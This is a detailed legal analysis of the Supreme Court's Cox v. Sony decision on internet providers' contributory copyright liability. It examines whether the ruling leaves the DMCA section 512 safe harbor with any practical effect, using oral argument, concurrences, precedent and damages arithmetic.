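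The Fourth Circuit's 2024 opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), shows how much the two questions overlapped. Much of the evidence that had defeated Cox's safe harbor defense in the BMG case was of the kind that now proved the claim against it. The judges thought the jury could reasonably see contempt for copyright law in Cox's internal emails and chats, and they pointed to its increasingly liberal procedures for handling notices. For instance, Cox had capped the notices it would accept from the recording industry's trade association, eventually at 600 a day.

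For hosts and search engines, the overlap was greater still, because the courts' test for contributory liability had come to resemble the takedown rule. The main example is Perfect 10 v. Amazon (2007). Perfect 10 sold photographs of models, and other websites had posted copies without permission. Perfect 10 argued that Google was contributorily liable because its image search linked to those websites. The trial judge thought Google had contributed too little to be liable, because it had not promoted the websites or given them significant revenue.

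The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. It held that a computer system operator can be liable if it knows that specific infringing material is available using its system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continues to provide access. The judges accepted that contributory liability requires intent, but held that a court could infer intent from a knowing failure to act. They sent the case back because the parties disputed whether Perfect 10's notices were adequate and whether Google had a feasible way to stop providing access.

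For a search engine, the obvious simple measure is to remove the link, which subsection (d) also requires after a notice if the search engine wants to keep its safe harbor. A company that received a good notice and left the link up would fail the condition and supply most of the evidence for a contributory infringement claim. Ochoa cites Perfect 10 in describing how contributory liability converged with the safe harbor for hosts. He refers in passing to a host's "duty" to remove material, although he knows it is a condition.

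Cotropia and Gibson agree that the liability rule for hosts "dovetailed neatly" with the hosts' safe harbor, but they think courts were wrong to hold access providers liable as well. In their view, Congress meant the DMCA to protect companies while judges worked out the rules of liability, and lower courts confused the protection with the rules. Their argument is good because Congress gave access providers no takedown condition. Yet in 2024 the Fifth Circuit applied the same approach as Perfect 10 to the internet provider Grande, for which the available measure was to close customers' accounts. The Supreme Court vacated that decision on April 6, 2026, and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it in light of Cox.

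The Ninth Circuit took the words "simple measures" from Netcom, a 1995 decision about an internet company that carried infringing messages to an electronic bulletin board. Netcom came three years before the DMCA, so the idea that a company should act once it knows about specific infringement was already in the case law when Congress wrote the takedown rule. The resemblance between the two tests therefore does not prove that judges copied the statute.

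Congress wrote the safe-harbor conditions, but court rulings on liability made them expensive for providers to ignore. The Supreme Court could therefore remove most of the pressure on access providers without interpreting the repeat-infringer provision. Congress could turn that condition into a duty only by penalizing the failure to meet it.

### What a known infringer could cost

The pressure the old rule created depended on the size of the possible award. Under 17 U.S.C. § 504 ("Remedies for infringement"), a copyright owner can choose, at any time before final judgment, to receive statutory damages instead of its actual losses and the infringer's profits. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful.

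The award depends on the number of works, not the number of times someone copied them. According to the official notes to the statute on govinfo, a single infringer of a single work owes one award, however many acts of infringement there were, and each additional work adds at least another minimum award. The size of the verdict in the Cox case therefore depended more on the 10,017 works than on the 163,148 notices.

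The jury found willful infringement, so it could choose any sum between about $7.5 million and $1.5 billion. The judge had told the jurors to award what was "fair under the circumstances" and to consider factors such as Cox's profits from the infringement, the expenses it had saved and the need to punish it. They chose $99,830.29 per work. Many statutory awards are at or near the minimum, so another provider would not necessarily do as badly as Cox, but it could not rule that out.

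Suppose a subscriber pays $600 a year, which for simplicity is all profit, and copyright owners accuse the subscriber of sharing ten works. A provider with no safe harbor that keeps the account for another year earns $600 and risks ten awards, which total at least $7,500. At that minimum, the provider loses money on average if its chance of being held liable is greater than 8% (the $600 fee divided by the $7,500 total).

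| Award per work | Total for 10,017 works | Total for ten works | Chance of liability above which keeping the account loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750, the minimum | $7.5 million | $7,500 | 8% |
| $30,000, the maximum without willfulness | $300.5 million | $300,000 | 0.2% |
| $99,830, the jury's rate in Cox | $1 billion | $998,300 | 0.06% |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $1.5 billion | $1.5 million | 0.04% |

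At the jury's rate, a chance of liability of about one in 1,660 was enough to make the customer not worth keeping. Even the customer in Cox's emails who paid $317.63 a month brought in only about $3,800 a year. If that customer had also shared ten works, the expected damages would have exceeded that revenue at any chance above 0.4%. A lawyer in 2019 would have been very unlikely to tell an internet provider that its risk was that low.

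This calculation is rough. It leaves out legal fees, which would make the account even less attractive, and the chance that the customer stays for years, which would make it more attractive. It also assumes that the ten works are not already in the lawsuit because of other subscribers. The parties may also dispute the number of works. Cox argued that all the songs on an album should count as one work, but the trial judge refused to reduce the total. If the subscriber's ten songs came from one album and a court accepted Cox's argument, the break-even chance would be ten times higher, or 80% at the minimum award and 0.6% at the jury's rate.

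Looking at one account also understates the pressure providers used to face. A provider could lose its safe harbor by neglecting its policy in general, though not over a single customer, and it then had no protection against claims about any of its customers. By giving up a few $600 accounts, it could protect itself against damages over all the rest. A rational provider would have closed those accounts even though no law required it to.

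Cox changed the chance of liability but not the range of statutory damages, so all the figures in the table stay the same. For an access provider that has not encouraged piracy, the chance of losing a contributory claim falls to practically zero. Expected damages fall accordingly, and the provider keeps its $600.

The provider still faces some risk of vicarious and direct liability, which the Court did not address. That risk is probably small for a company that charges a flat fee, at least in the Fourth Circuit, but small risks matter when awards are this large. If the provider put the chance of liability at one in a thousand, the expected cost for the ten works would be $7.50 at the minimum award and $998 at the Cox jury's rate. It would keep the subscriber if it expected the minimum, but close the account if it feared an award like the one in Cox.

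## Whether Congress assumed that access providers were liable

Before the Supreme Court ruled, Sony and the other music companies argued that Cox was wrong about the law because a win for Cox would make the safe harbor "a nullity", according to a news report on their brief, *Sony tells SCOTUS that people accused of piracy aren’t “innocent grandmothers”*. That argument could fail even if the ruling left the safe harbor with no effect.

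The argument has four steps:

1. Congress does not write pointless provisions.
2. A safe harbor for access providers is pointless unless they can be liable for serving customers they know are infringing.
3. Congress therefore assumed in 1998 that they could be liable for this.
4. Courts should keep the liability that Congress assumed.

At oral argument in December 2025, Paul Clement, the music companies' lawyer, asked why Congress would have limited a liability that did not exist. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, he said that Cox's rule would make the DMCA "a dead letter". SCOTUSblog reported that several justices raised the same concern.

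### Protection from a liability that might not exist

In her concurrence, Sotomayor quoted the usual rule that courts "give effect, if possible, to every clause and word of a statute". Courts normally use this rule to choose between readings of an unclear text, but the meaning of the safe harbor's text was not in dispute. The music companies were using the rule to settle a question about judge-made law outside section 512. Congress can judge whether a provision is useful only when it votes, so a safe harbor that made sense in 1998 was not pointless, even if later rulings left it with little effect.

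In 1998, protection was worth having even if access providers faced only a risk of liability. Cox Communications' *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2025) makes this point: "You build a safe harbor because you expect storms". Suppose a provider thought there was a 10% chance that courts would hold companies like it liable, and expected to owe $10 million if they did. Protection would have been worth $1 million to it, plus any savings in legal fees. If courts later decided that such companies owed nothing, the provider would not have needed the protection, but it would still have been reasonable for Congress to offer it.

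At argument, Justice Elena Kagan seemed to agree with Cox's lawyer, Joshua Rosenkranz, that Congress may have wanted a safe harbor because nobody knew what the liability rule was. She was more concerned about what the safe harbor would do once the Court had settled that rule, and Rosenkranz conceded that it would do nothing.

The safe harbor also covers direct infringement claims over the temporary copies that access providers make while carrying data. They would have wanted protection from those claims even if nobody had thought of suing them for continuing to serve customers who infringe.

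But this reply does not fully explain the conditions. Whether a company closes repeat infringers' accounts has nothing to do with the copies its equipment makes automatically. The repeat-infringer condition is therefore better evidence for Sony than the safe harbor itself, because it suggests that Congress was also thinking about providers that keep serving infringers. But Congress wrote one condition for all four safe harbors and may have been thinking mainly of companies that store or link to material.

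Cox also argued that, because section 512 has safe harbors for four kinds of company, the music companies could not rely on the mere fact that Congress passed it. They had to rely on the decision to include access providers. Cox suggested that Congress included them because leaving them out might have implied that they were liable. Cox offered no evidence that anyone in Congress had reasoned this way, but Congress could have included access providers for this reason even if it thought them the least blameworthy of the four.

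### What the law was in 1998

Clement argued that Congress had good reason to expect access providers to be liable, because courts were already moving toward that view. He told the justices that a Senate report on the bill had looked at three recent cases, and he relied most on Netcom, a 1995 case.

In that case, a critic of the Church of Scientology posted some of its copyrighted writings to an online discussion group through a small bulletin board that Netcom connected to the internet. The court ruled that Netcom was not directly liable for copies its computers made automatically. It also rejected vicarious liability, because Netcom charged a fixed fee and did not profit from the infringement. But it let the contributory infringement claim go forward, because Netcom had received a complaint and a jury might find that it knew about the infringement and failed to take simple measures to limit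 the damage.

Clement told the justices that in Netcom "there was material contribution liability". That overstates the decision, since the court only refused to throw out the claim before trial. Rosenkranz said that by 1998 no court had ultimately held an internet provider liable. Clement also cited Playboy v. Frena (1993), which did end in liability, but the defendant ran a bulletin board that stored and displayed photographs its users had uploaded, and the court found direct infringement.

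Netcom also differed from a modern access provider because it kept users' messages on its own computers for days and could therefore delete a posting without disconnecting anyone. Rosenkranz went further, saying that before section 512(a) there was "no such thing as a conduit ISP," meaning an internet service provider that only carries data. He said companies like AOL were hosting content at the time.

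One part of the Netcom dispute does resemble Cox. The copyright owners had asked Netcom to keep the critic off the internet, and Netcom replied that this would cut off hundreds of other users of the same bulletin board. So the problem of shared connections already existed when Congress wrote the repeat-infringer condition, and the words "in appropriate circumstances" allow for it.

The committee reports on the bill do not describe a settled rule either. In the Senate report, the Judiciary Committee wrote that it was leaving "current law in its evolving state". In another passage, which Cox quoted in its brief, the committee said that the new section would not affect whether a provider had infringed, and that courts would decide that under the existing doctrines of direct, vicarious and contributory liability.

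In their brief, the music companies said the safe harbor rested on an understanding that providers face "legal exposure for infringements that may occur" when they continue service. The committees used the same words in their reports, where they promised providers "greater certainty" about that exposure. That promise suggests the committees thought the law was unclear, which fits the Congressional Research Service's account that technology companies came to Congress worried about uncertainty.

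The evidence from 1998 therefore supports part of Sony's claim, since it shows Congress knew that contributory liability existed and might reach internet companies. But it does not show a settled belief that a company would owe damages merely for keeping a known infringer connected. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Former Members of Congress* (2025) supports Sony, but the views of some former legislators 27 years later are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole assumed.

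### Whether Congress was relying on the risk

Justice Jackson made a better argument for Sony's side. She quoted the House report, which said the committee wanted to "preserve strong incentives for service providers and copyright owners to cooperate". In her view, Congress had used the risk of common-law liability to encourage that cooperation, and the incentive would disappear if the Court removed the risk. This argument works even if the law in 1998 was uncertain, because Congress could rely on the risk of liability without believing that providers would definitely lose.

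Rosenkranz answered that Congress had no unified view of what the liability rules would be and had left the law to evolve. Jackson replied that the law in its evolving state "allowed for liability under certain circumstances". She worried that a ruling for Cox would rule out that liability.

Sotomayor added in her concurrence that Congress did not exempt access providers outright. If Congress had only wanted to protect them from uncertain liability, an exemption would have been simpler than a conditional safe harbor. Congress evidently wanted something in return for the protection. The majority did not answer this point in its short passage on the DMCA.

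Jackson and Sotomayor are probably right about the purpose of the safe harbor. But Congress chose an incentive whose strength depended on liability rules made by judges, who could narrow those rules as well as expand them. If Congress had written a penalty for keeping repeat infringers, or defined contributory liability in the statute, no court could have weakened the incentive by reinterpreting the common law. A judge shaping the liability rules can still treat the lost incentive as a disadvantage of narrowing them, but it is one consideration among several, including the harm of cutting off a household or a hospital.

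The rule Sony proposed might not have secured much cooperation. Kagan pointed out that if liability depended on knowledge, Cox's best response to losing would be to stop reading the notices. Clement answered that courts would treat this as willful blindness, which he thought would satisfy the common-law standard. He may have been right, but providers and copyright owners would have had to litigate which notices a provider could safely ignore.

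### The federal government's position

Malcolm Stewart, a deputy solicitor general, argued in the Supreme Court for the federal government, which supported Cox. When Justice Sotomayor asked what would still encourage providers to control infringement, he admitted that "not much economic incentive would be left" and questioned whether that was a bad thing.

Stewart asked the justices to imagine that a jury had found someone to be a repeat infringer. A judge could award damages and order the person to stop infringing, but in Stewart's view could not ban them from ever using the internet again, because a court order has to fit the wrong. He thought it made little sense to press providers to do in response to notices what a court could not do after a trial. He contrasted this with the takedown procedure, which removes particular material and leaves the rest of a platform in use. He said the DMCA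 does not provide for the kind of notices sent to Cox.

Sotomayor objected that this was Stewart's thinking, whereas Congress had thought providers needed some inducement. The statute's text supports her. The repeat-infringer condition applies to access providers as well as hosts, and subsection (j) lets a judge order an access provider to close an infringing subscriber's account. Congress was therefore willing to let people lose their connections in some cases. Losing one provider is not a ban from the internet, although the difference is small for someone who has no other provider.

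In the government's brief, which Cox quoted, Stewart had a narrower answer to Sony's inference. The government argued that the music companies were asking for "the very inference that Section 512(l) disapproves" by treating section 512 as evidence of what the common law is or should be. This is not quite right, because section 512(l) concerns a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbor. The music companies were reasoning from the safe harbor's existence, and would have made the same argument about a provider that had never tried to qualify.

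Still, section 512(l) shows that Congress expected some providers to fail the conditions and owe nothing. Grande (2025), the internet provider in the Fifth Circuit case, similarly argued in a brief supporting Cox that Congress had preserved every defense without deciding whether providers could be liable for passive conduct. The music companies could accept this but say that section 512(l) protects providers that did not know about the infringement.

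### Whether courts had to keep the liability

The last step in Sony's argument is the weakest. The claim that a safe harbor needs some liability to protect against is reasonable if "liability" means a risk of liability. But if Congress assumed only that providers might be liable, courts had no established liability to preserve. Even if Congress had believed that providers were already liable, its belief about judge-made law would not have had the force of law. As Rosenkranz said at argument, "You can't infer liability from the blank page."

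Lyons (2026) argues in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* that because judges developed contributory liability, Congress should be able to protect against a possible expansion of it without seeming to invite or approve that expansion. Otherwise, a legislature would strengthen a doubtful legal theory by protecting an industry from it.

Lyons assumes that holding access providers liable would have expanded liability. The music companies thought it was an ordinary use of the Gershwin test, which was already 27 years old in 1998. The hedging argument requires only that Congress was unsure how far judges would go, whichever side was right. The Senate committee's remark about evolving law suggests that Congress was unsure.

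Sotomayor made the best case for treating Congress's assumptions as binding. She argued that the Court should be especially careful to follow its precedents when Congress has based legislation on them, and Congress passed the DMCA 14 years after the Betamax decision. Congress could rely on that decision's recognition of contributory liability in copyright law. But the decision did not settle whether a company that knowingly continues to serve an infringer is liable, and the Court decided Grokster seven years after the DMCA passed, so Congress had no answer from the Court to rely on. Sotomayor herself did not think that the DMCA made Cox liable.

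Cox was not entirely consistent about drawing inferences from silence. According to the law firm Miller Johnson (2025), Cox also argued that the safe harbor showed Congress did not regard serving infringing customers as contributory infringement in itself, because otherwise it would have required providers to terminate them. This argument has the same weakness as Sony's. Congress may have made termination optional because it thought serving these customers was lawful, because it expected common-law liability to push providers to terminate them, or because it had no agreed view.

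A question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett showed how heavily Sony relied on inferring liability from the DMCA. She asked whether copyright owners could also send notices to an electric company, since nobody can use a modem without power. Stewart predicted that Clement would point to the DMCA, which singles out internet companies, as a reason to infer liability for them. Clement agreed, and added that an internet provider supplies the means of infringement more directly. The point about directness is a normal argument about contributory liability, but the inference from the DMCA would make a company easier to sue because Congress had offered it a defense.

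### Leaving the question to Congress

Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked Clement why the Court should not leave the matter to Congress. He said that no statute expressly created secondary liability for copyright infringement and that the Court reads implied rights to sue narrowly. He suggested that this could be "a kind of tiebreaker" between the competing policy arguments.

Clement answered that it was too late to say that Congress had not endorsed secondary liability. Besides the safe harbors, he cited the 1976 addition of the words "to authorize" to copyright owners' rights, and section 1201(c)(2), another part of the DMCA. Section 1201 bans breaking digital locks, but subsection (c)(2) preserves the existing rules on vicarious and contributory liability, so Congress almost certainly thought that those rules existed.

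Justice Neil Gorsuch was willing to assume all of that, but he said Congress still had not defined "the contours" of secondary liability. He asked whether that was a reason to be cautious about expanding it. Clement replied that caution meant not going beyond the common law. Gorsuch had identified a weakness in Clement's argument. Each provision Clement cited is evidence that Congress knew about contributory liability, but none specifies what a copyright owner must prove. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both later joined the majority.

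In *No Safe Harbor*, a CircleID commentary on the ruling, Philip Corwin objects that the Court in effect left the question to Congress while supplying its own answer. But the Court had to decide who won, and the losing side would have needed a new law either way. Copyright owners now need one to restore liability, just as internet providers would have needed one to escape it if Cox had lost.

But the Court could have ruled more narrowly. Gorsuch suggested holding only that contributory liability requires purpose and that knowledge alone does not prove it, then sending the case back to the Fourth Circuit. Stewart said the Court could "absolutely do that", though the government preferred a rule that spelled out the two kinds of proof the majority later adopted. He wanted to confine that rule to generic products sold to a mass audience. He asked the Court to leave open other ways of proving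 purpose when a company gives one person special help, knowing that they will use it to break the law.

The majority did not spell out that limit in its two-part rule for service providers. Gorsuch had said at argument that such special help would probably count as tailored to infringement anyway. His narrower ruling would still have ended the Fourth Circuit's knowledge test, while leaving lower courts free to consider other evidence of purpose until Congress acted.

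## The argument that the ruling leaves the safe harbor with no effect

The majority chose a broader rule over Gorsuch's narrower option. A week after the decision, *Justices' Cox Decision Fuels Debate Over DMCA's Relevance* (Moreno, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how much the safe harbor still mattered. Philip Corwin took the most extreme position, writing in his CircleID commentary that the Court had "gutted" the safe harbor and "stripped it of all practical effect".

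### Corwin's case

Corwin compares two protections from liability. The first is the safe harbor in section 512, which a provider gets only by meeting certain conditions and can lose, as Cox did.

The second shield comes from the Cox ruling, and Corwin calls it a "non-inducement safe harbor". It protects a provider whose service has substantial lawful uses, as long as the provider does not encourage customers to infringe or build in features that facilitate infringement. Nearly every legitimate company already meets these conditions, so it can, in his words, "just do nothing".

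If the ruling gives companies wider protection than the safe harbor does, and for free, no sensible company would pay to qualify for the safe harbor. Suppose a broadband company spends $2 million a year on staff who read infringement notices, warn customers and disconnect some of them. Before the ruling, that spending protected it from an award like the one against Cox. On Corwin's account, the company could now dismiss the staff and be just as safe. He calls what remains a "Zombie law", although he accepts that the DMCA's separate ban on breaking digital locks is still in force.

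Corwin also accuses the justices of "SCOTUS (Supreme Court of the United States) nullification". A jury nullifies a law when it acquits someone it believes is guilty, perhaps because it thinks the law unjust or the punishment too harsh. Corwin thinks the justices did something similar, though their ruling affects every later case rather than just one. In his view, they feared that a win for Sony would threaten providers with ruinous damages and push them to disconnect large numbers of innocent people, so they neutralized an act of Congress without finding it unconstitutional.

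Corwin's evidence comes mostly from the oral argument. Justice Samuel Alito asked how Sony's rule could work for a university account shared by perhaps 50,000 students, and Stewart called it "extremely overbroad" to end all of a customer's internet access over infringement. Corwin also wonders whether Cox would have won if it had faced a penalty of a few million dollars instead of $1 billion.

Yet he does not much regret the end of the safe harbor, and objects more to the way it ended. He describes the DMCA as a "flawed attempt" to deal with online distribution in the Web's earliest days, and thinks it should not govern companies almost thirty years later. He cites a Pew Research Center figure that only 41% of American adults had internet access in 1998, when most people connected through slow dial-up modems and the iPhone was nine years away. He writes that takedowns have since become a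 game of whack-a-mole because the same files quickly reappear elsewhere.

### The concession and the concurrence

Corwin's best evidence is an exchange between Justice Kagan and Cox's lawyer, Rosenkranz, in the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript. Rosenkranz agreed that under his rule Cox could be "the worst corporate citizen of all time" and still not be liable. Kagan then asked why anybody would care about qualifying for the safe harbor if there was no liability in the first place, and whether it would do anything once the Court had adopted his rule. He began to explain what had changed in 27 years, but she interrupted to ask, "You agree?" and he replied, "Correct. Yes, I agree."

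Justice Barrett had already drawn a similar admission from Rosenkranz. She asked whether Cox warned its customers in order to get the safe harbor, and whether it would face any risk of liability if it won. He agreed that it would face none, but said Cox would still act as a good corporate citizen.

In her concurrence, Sotomayor relied on the answer to Kagan when she wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". In her view, the majority had removed the incentive Congress gave providers to act against infringement.

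She gave two examples. In one, an access provider sells a connection to a company it knows runs a website hosting only pirated material. In the other, a customer walks into a store and says he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. She is right that neither seller would be liable under the majority's rule. The second example also shows how the rule could put careful providers at a disadvantage, since a customer they disconnect can move to a less careful competitor.

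Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* agrees with Corwin and asks why anyone needs additional defenses if there is no liability. The post calls the safe harbor "mere surplusage", a legal term for words in a statute that have no effect. It also says the ruling contradicts the DMCA's "clear language" about disconnecting repeat infringers. But the ruling doesn't contradict that language, which only sets a condition of the safe harbor and doesn't impose an obligation.

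### Where the argument goes wrong

Corwin does not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. A defense matters only where liability is possible.
2. After Cox, ordinary providers, meaning those that neither induce infringement nor sell a service tailored to it, face no contributory liability.
3. Contributory liability is all that the safe harbor guards against.
4. The safe harbor therefore has no effect for ordinary providers.

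The first premise seems obvious, though it needs some qualification, and the second is the Court's holding. The conclusion depends on the third, because a provider that is safe from contributory claims might still be directly or vicariously liable, and would then want a defense that covered those claims.

The third premise conflicts with the wording of section 512, which also covers direct and vicarious claims. In *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit noted that Congress had not excluded any kind of copyright liability from the law's protection.

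Corwin first describes the safe harbor, correctly, as a defense against "copyright infringement liability". Later in the same part of his article, he calls it a defense to "allegations of contributory copyright liability", and only this narrower description supports his conclusion. He knew of at least one other kind of liability, because he reports that the jury found Cox vicariously liable. Even the majority's description of the safe harbor as a defense to secondary liability covers vicarious claims.

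His two shields differ in other ways as well:

| | Safe harbor in section 512 | Rule in Cox |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Direct, contributory and vicarious | Contributory only |
| What the provider must do | Meet the conditions | Avoid inducing infringement or selling a service tailored to it |
| Who has the burden of proof | The provider, which must show that it met the conditions | The copyright owner, who must show inducement or tailoring |
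| Result | No damages, and only a few kinds of court order | No contributory liability, so no damages or court orders on that claim |

Corwin is right that far more companies can satisfy the rule in Cox than can meet the safe harbor's conditions, and the burden of proof also makes the rule better for them. But the rule covers only contributory infringement, which is one of the three kinds of claim. It also isn't really a safe harbor, because the majority was defining contributory infringement, not excusing it.

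He understates the ruling's protection of providers in one respect, when he writes that they must avoid features that facilitate infringement. A general service with one such feature still has substantial lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement. A court might, however, treat the feature as evidence of inducement. Rosenkranz gave the example of an internet provider that built in a tool to hide its customers' addresses from companies like MarkMonitor, and even he thought that would show a purpose of fostering infringement.

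### Access providers and everyone else

Rosenkranz made his concession on behalf of an access provider, in a case about contributory liability. Later in the same argument, he told Jackson that in 1998 four types of service provider had faced "all sorts of theories of liability", including direct liability "because you have to copy". Jackson interrupted him before he finished, but he evidently thought the safe harbors had covered more than contributory claims.

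Sotomayor's passage is also limited. She wrote about "ISPs" (internet service providers), and in describing the safe harbor she cited subsection (a), which covers access providers. Corwin quotes her and Rosenkranz but applies their words to every "online service provider", a term he also uses for companies that cache, store or link to material.

That difference matters because hosts face a more serious risk of direct liability. Stewart saw "no plausible theory of direct liability" against Cox, which only provided infrastructure, but he told the justices that the risk was greater for a platform like YouTube, where the infringing video itself appears. If a court considers the platform to be publicly performing the video, the platform's intent is irrelevant, because direct infringement requires none. Because the majority's intent requirement gives a host no defense to a direct claim, Ochoa expects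 hosts to keep following the takedown procedure.

Corwin could repair his argument by replacing the third premise. He could argue that, whatever the statute covers, only contributory claims seriously threaten providers in practice. That is plausible for access providers, at least those that charge a flat fee, but not for hosts.

Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* takes a position between Corwin's and the view that nothing has changed. The law firm thinks the ruling raises doubts about how much companies still need the safe harbors, but also says the DMCA "remains an effective defense" and that vicarious and direct claims survive. This fits the statute better than Corwin's view does. But Goodwin advises "services of all types" to consider adjusting their takedown and repeat-infringer procedures, and following that advice is riskier for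 a host than for an access provider.

### The charge of nullification

"Nullification" is the wrong word for the ruling in Cox. A jury nullifies a law by refusing to apply it to someone the jury believes has broken it, whereas the justices concluded that Cox was not liable. Nor did they refuse to apply the safe harbor, which Cox had lost the right to invoke in 2018. A provider that meets the safe harbor's conditions today has the same protection it had before the ruling.

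Suppose Congress lets landlords deduct repair costs from their taxable rent, and a court later rules that the tax never applied to rent. The deduction is now worthless to landlords, but the court has not nullified it.

Corwin may be right that the justices worried about disconnecting innocent people, since several of them raised the problem at argument. But Thomas based the decision on the Court's precedents and its reluctance to expand them, not on that concern. He never suggested that anyone has a right to internet access, although Corwin finds such a right "implicit" in the holding. Even if the concern influenced the majority, judges often consider consequences when they develop common-law rules.

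Corwin also misstates what was at stake. The Fourth Circuit had thrown out the $1 billion award, as the Supreme Court noted in its opinion, but Corwin and Goodwin both write that the appeals court left the judgment in place. If Sony had won, a new jury would have set the damages, and the legal minimum for the 10,017 works was about $7.5 million. An award not far above the "few $million" in Corwin's hypothetical was therefore possible. His suspicion about the justices' motives could still be correct, because the maximum remained $1.5 billion, but a ruling for Sony would not by itself have made Cox pay $1 billion.

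Corwin is also too quick to claim the support of all nine justices. They agreed that Cox should win, but Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the rule that he blames for ending the safe harbor. He answers that Sotomayor undermined her own objection by finding Cox not liable, and so confirmed that the safe harbor had ended. That does not follow, because she left room for liability when a provider knows which person is infringing.

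Alito had described such a case at argument. A copyright owner tells a provider that an account with a single user has infringed 50 times in six months. The provider sends a tepid warning, and the user infringes 50 more times. Rosenkranz said the provider would not be liable however long this went on, and he was right under the majority's rule. Under Sotomayor's approach, a court might well hold the provider liable, so the provider would have a reason to want the safe harbor.

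Such cases may be uncommon. Rosenkranz said that of the 49 Cox accounts with more than a hundred notices, only one belonged to a single-family home, and even there Cox did not know who was infringing. Sotomayor's approach would have preserved some, but perhaps not much, of the safe harbor's value to access providers.

### Whether the safe harbor covers inducement

Inducement claims survived Cox. If the safe harbor can protect a provider against them, it still has some effect on contributory liability, the only kind of liability that Corwin discusses.

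Sotomayor wrote in a footnote that access providers could still be liable if they designed their service to facilitate infringement or promoted it as "infringement friendly". But she said the safe harbor was not meant to help such providers, because it requires a provider to reasonably implement a policy against repeat infringers. She seems to have assumed that a company cannot invite infringers and also make a reasonable effort to remove them.

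The Ninth Circuit was less certain in *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung*. Fung ran isoHunt and other websites that collected torrent files, which BitTorrent users need to find and download films and music. He also ran trackers, servers that connect people sharing the same file. For a time, isoHunt listed the 20 highest-grossing films then in US theaters and invited users to upload a torrent file for each. Fung personally helped people find films, play pirated copies and burn them onto DVDs. The court held that no reasonable jury could doubt that he had intended his services to be used for infringement.

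The trial judge had ruled that inducement is inherently incompatible with the safe harbors. The appeals court disagreed because the statute does not exclude inducement claims. The judges could also imagine a company that induced infringement but had a policy of removing proven repeat infringers. They said they were "not clairvoyant enough" to rule out every such case, so they told courts to decide liability and safe harbor protection separately.

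Fung still lost all three safe harbors he claimed. His claim under subsection (a) for his trackers failed because that subsection covers connections between points that a user specifies. Users of his trackers chose only a file, and the tracker selected which computers would supply it.

He did not qualify for the safe harbor in subsection (c) because he knew of facts that made the infringement obvious. Anyone would have realized that the new films he was asking for were under copyright and that random members of the public had no license to share them. He also profited directly from infringement that he could control. His income came from advertising, which he had sold by pointing to popular films and television shows, and his encouragement gave him substantial influence over what users did. His knowledge also disqualified him under subsection (d). The court insisted that inducement did not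 automatically disqualify him, but much of the evidence that he had induced infringement was also evidence that he failed the safe harbors' conditions.

Those conditions about knowledge and profit apply to hosts and search engines, and subsection (a) has no equivalent. Under the reasoning in Fung, an access provider therefore has a better chance than a host of qualifying for the safe harbor. A broadband company might advertise its fast connections as ideal for pirating films, while its compliance staff consistently close the accounts of repeat infringers. Its equipment carries data automatically between points that its customers choose, so it would probably meet the conditions in subsection (a). The dispute would be about whether it had reasonably implemented its policy on repeat infringers.

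Sotomayor would presumably say it had not. But the condition concerns how a company treats repeat infringers, and the statute does not mention advertising, so the Ninth Circuit's case-by-case approach fits the text better. Her footnote does not bind other courts, and Fung does not bind courts outside the western states. A copyright owner could also argue that this company's liability arises from its advertising rather than from carrying data, which would put the claim outside subsection (a).

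A company that openly seeks pirates as customers is unlikely to disconnect them conscientiously. The safe harbor is more likely to matter to a provider that faces an inducement claim but denies that it encouraged infringement.

### What a defense is worth to an innocent provider

Contrary to the first premise, a defense can matter even where liability is not possible, because being sued is expensive. A provider that would eventually win may still want a defense that ends the case sooner.

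When a claim rests only on a provider's knowledge of infringement, the rule in Cox usually lets the provider end the case sooner than the safe harbor would. Stewart told the justices that one advantage of spelling out the rule was sparing internet providers the "burdens of litigation". If a copyright owner alleges only that a provider sold a general service and failed to stop misuse, a judge can dismiss the case before the two sides gather evidence. A provider can rarely win on the safe harbor that early, because it has to prove how it carried out its policy.

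Inducement claims are harder to dismiss. Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will now argue that a provider's knowledge of specific infringing material shows its intent. He thinks this argument fails if judges take Cox literally, though one court has already distinguished the ruling on similar grounds, which he considers tenuous. A provider facing such a claim might have to defend its motives to a jury, with its employees' emails as evidence. If the court followed Fung, a provider with a good policy and clear records could instead ask the judge to rule that it owed no damages, whatever its motives.

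Suppose such a case would cost $3 million to defend through trial, with a 5% chance of a $50 million award. The expected cost is $5.5 million. If the provider has a 60% chance of ending the case through the safe harbor after spending $1 million, and otherwise goes to trial as before, the expected cost falls to $2.8 million. The safe harbor therefore saves the provider $2.7 million per lawsuit on average.

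Whether that justifies the policy depends on how often copyright owners sue and what the policy costs. A provider that expects one such lawsuit every ten years saves an average of $270,000 a year. If its policy costs $2 million a year, as in the earlier example, the provider would be better off without the policy, at least for these claims. On those numbers, Corwin would be wrong that the safe harbor has no effect but right that the company has little reason to pay for it. If automation cut the policy's cost to $200,000 a year, the company should keep it.

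## What the safe harbor still does for access providers

Corwin's claim that the ruling left the safe harbor with no effect is strongest for access providers. The record labels' cases against them rested mainly on what the providers knew, and knowledge no longer makes a provider contributorily liable. But a copyright owner can still accuse an access provider of inducing infringement, selling a service tailored to it, profiting from it vicariously, or infringing directly by passing data along. The owner can seek a court order as well as damages. The section 512(a) safe harbor is useful to a provider if one of these claims might succeed without it.

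### Inducement and tailored services

Providers don't need the safe harbor to defeat a claim that their service is tailored to infringement, because no court is likely to find that ordinary internet access is. Grande Communications' *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision* (2026), filed in its own case after Cox, cites a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision that said internet access "can hardly be said" to lack substantial lawful uses.

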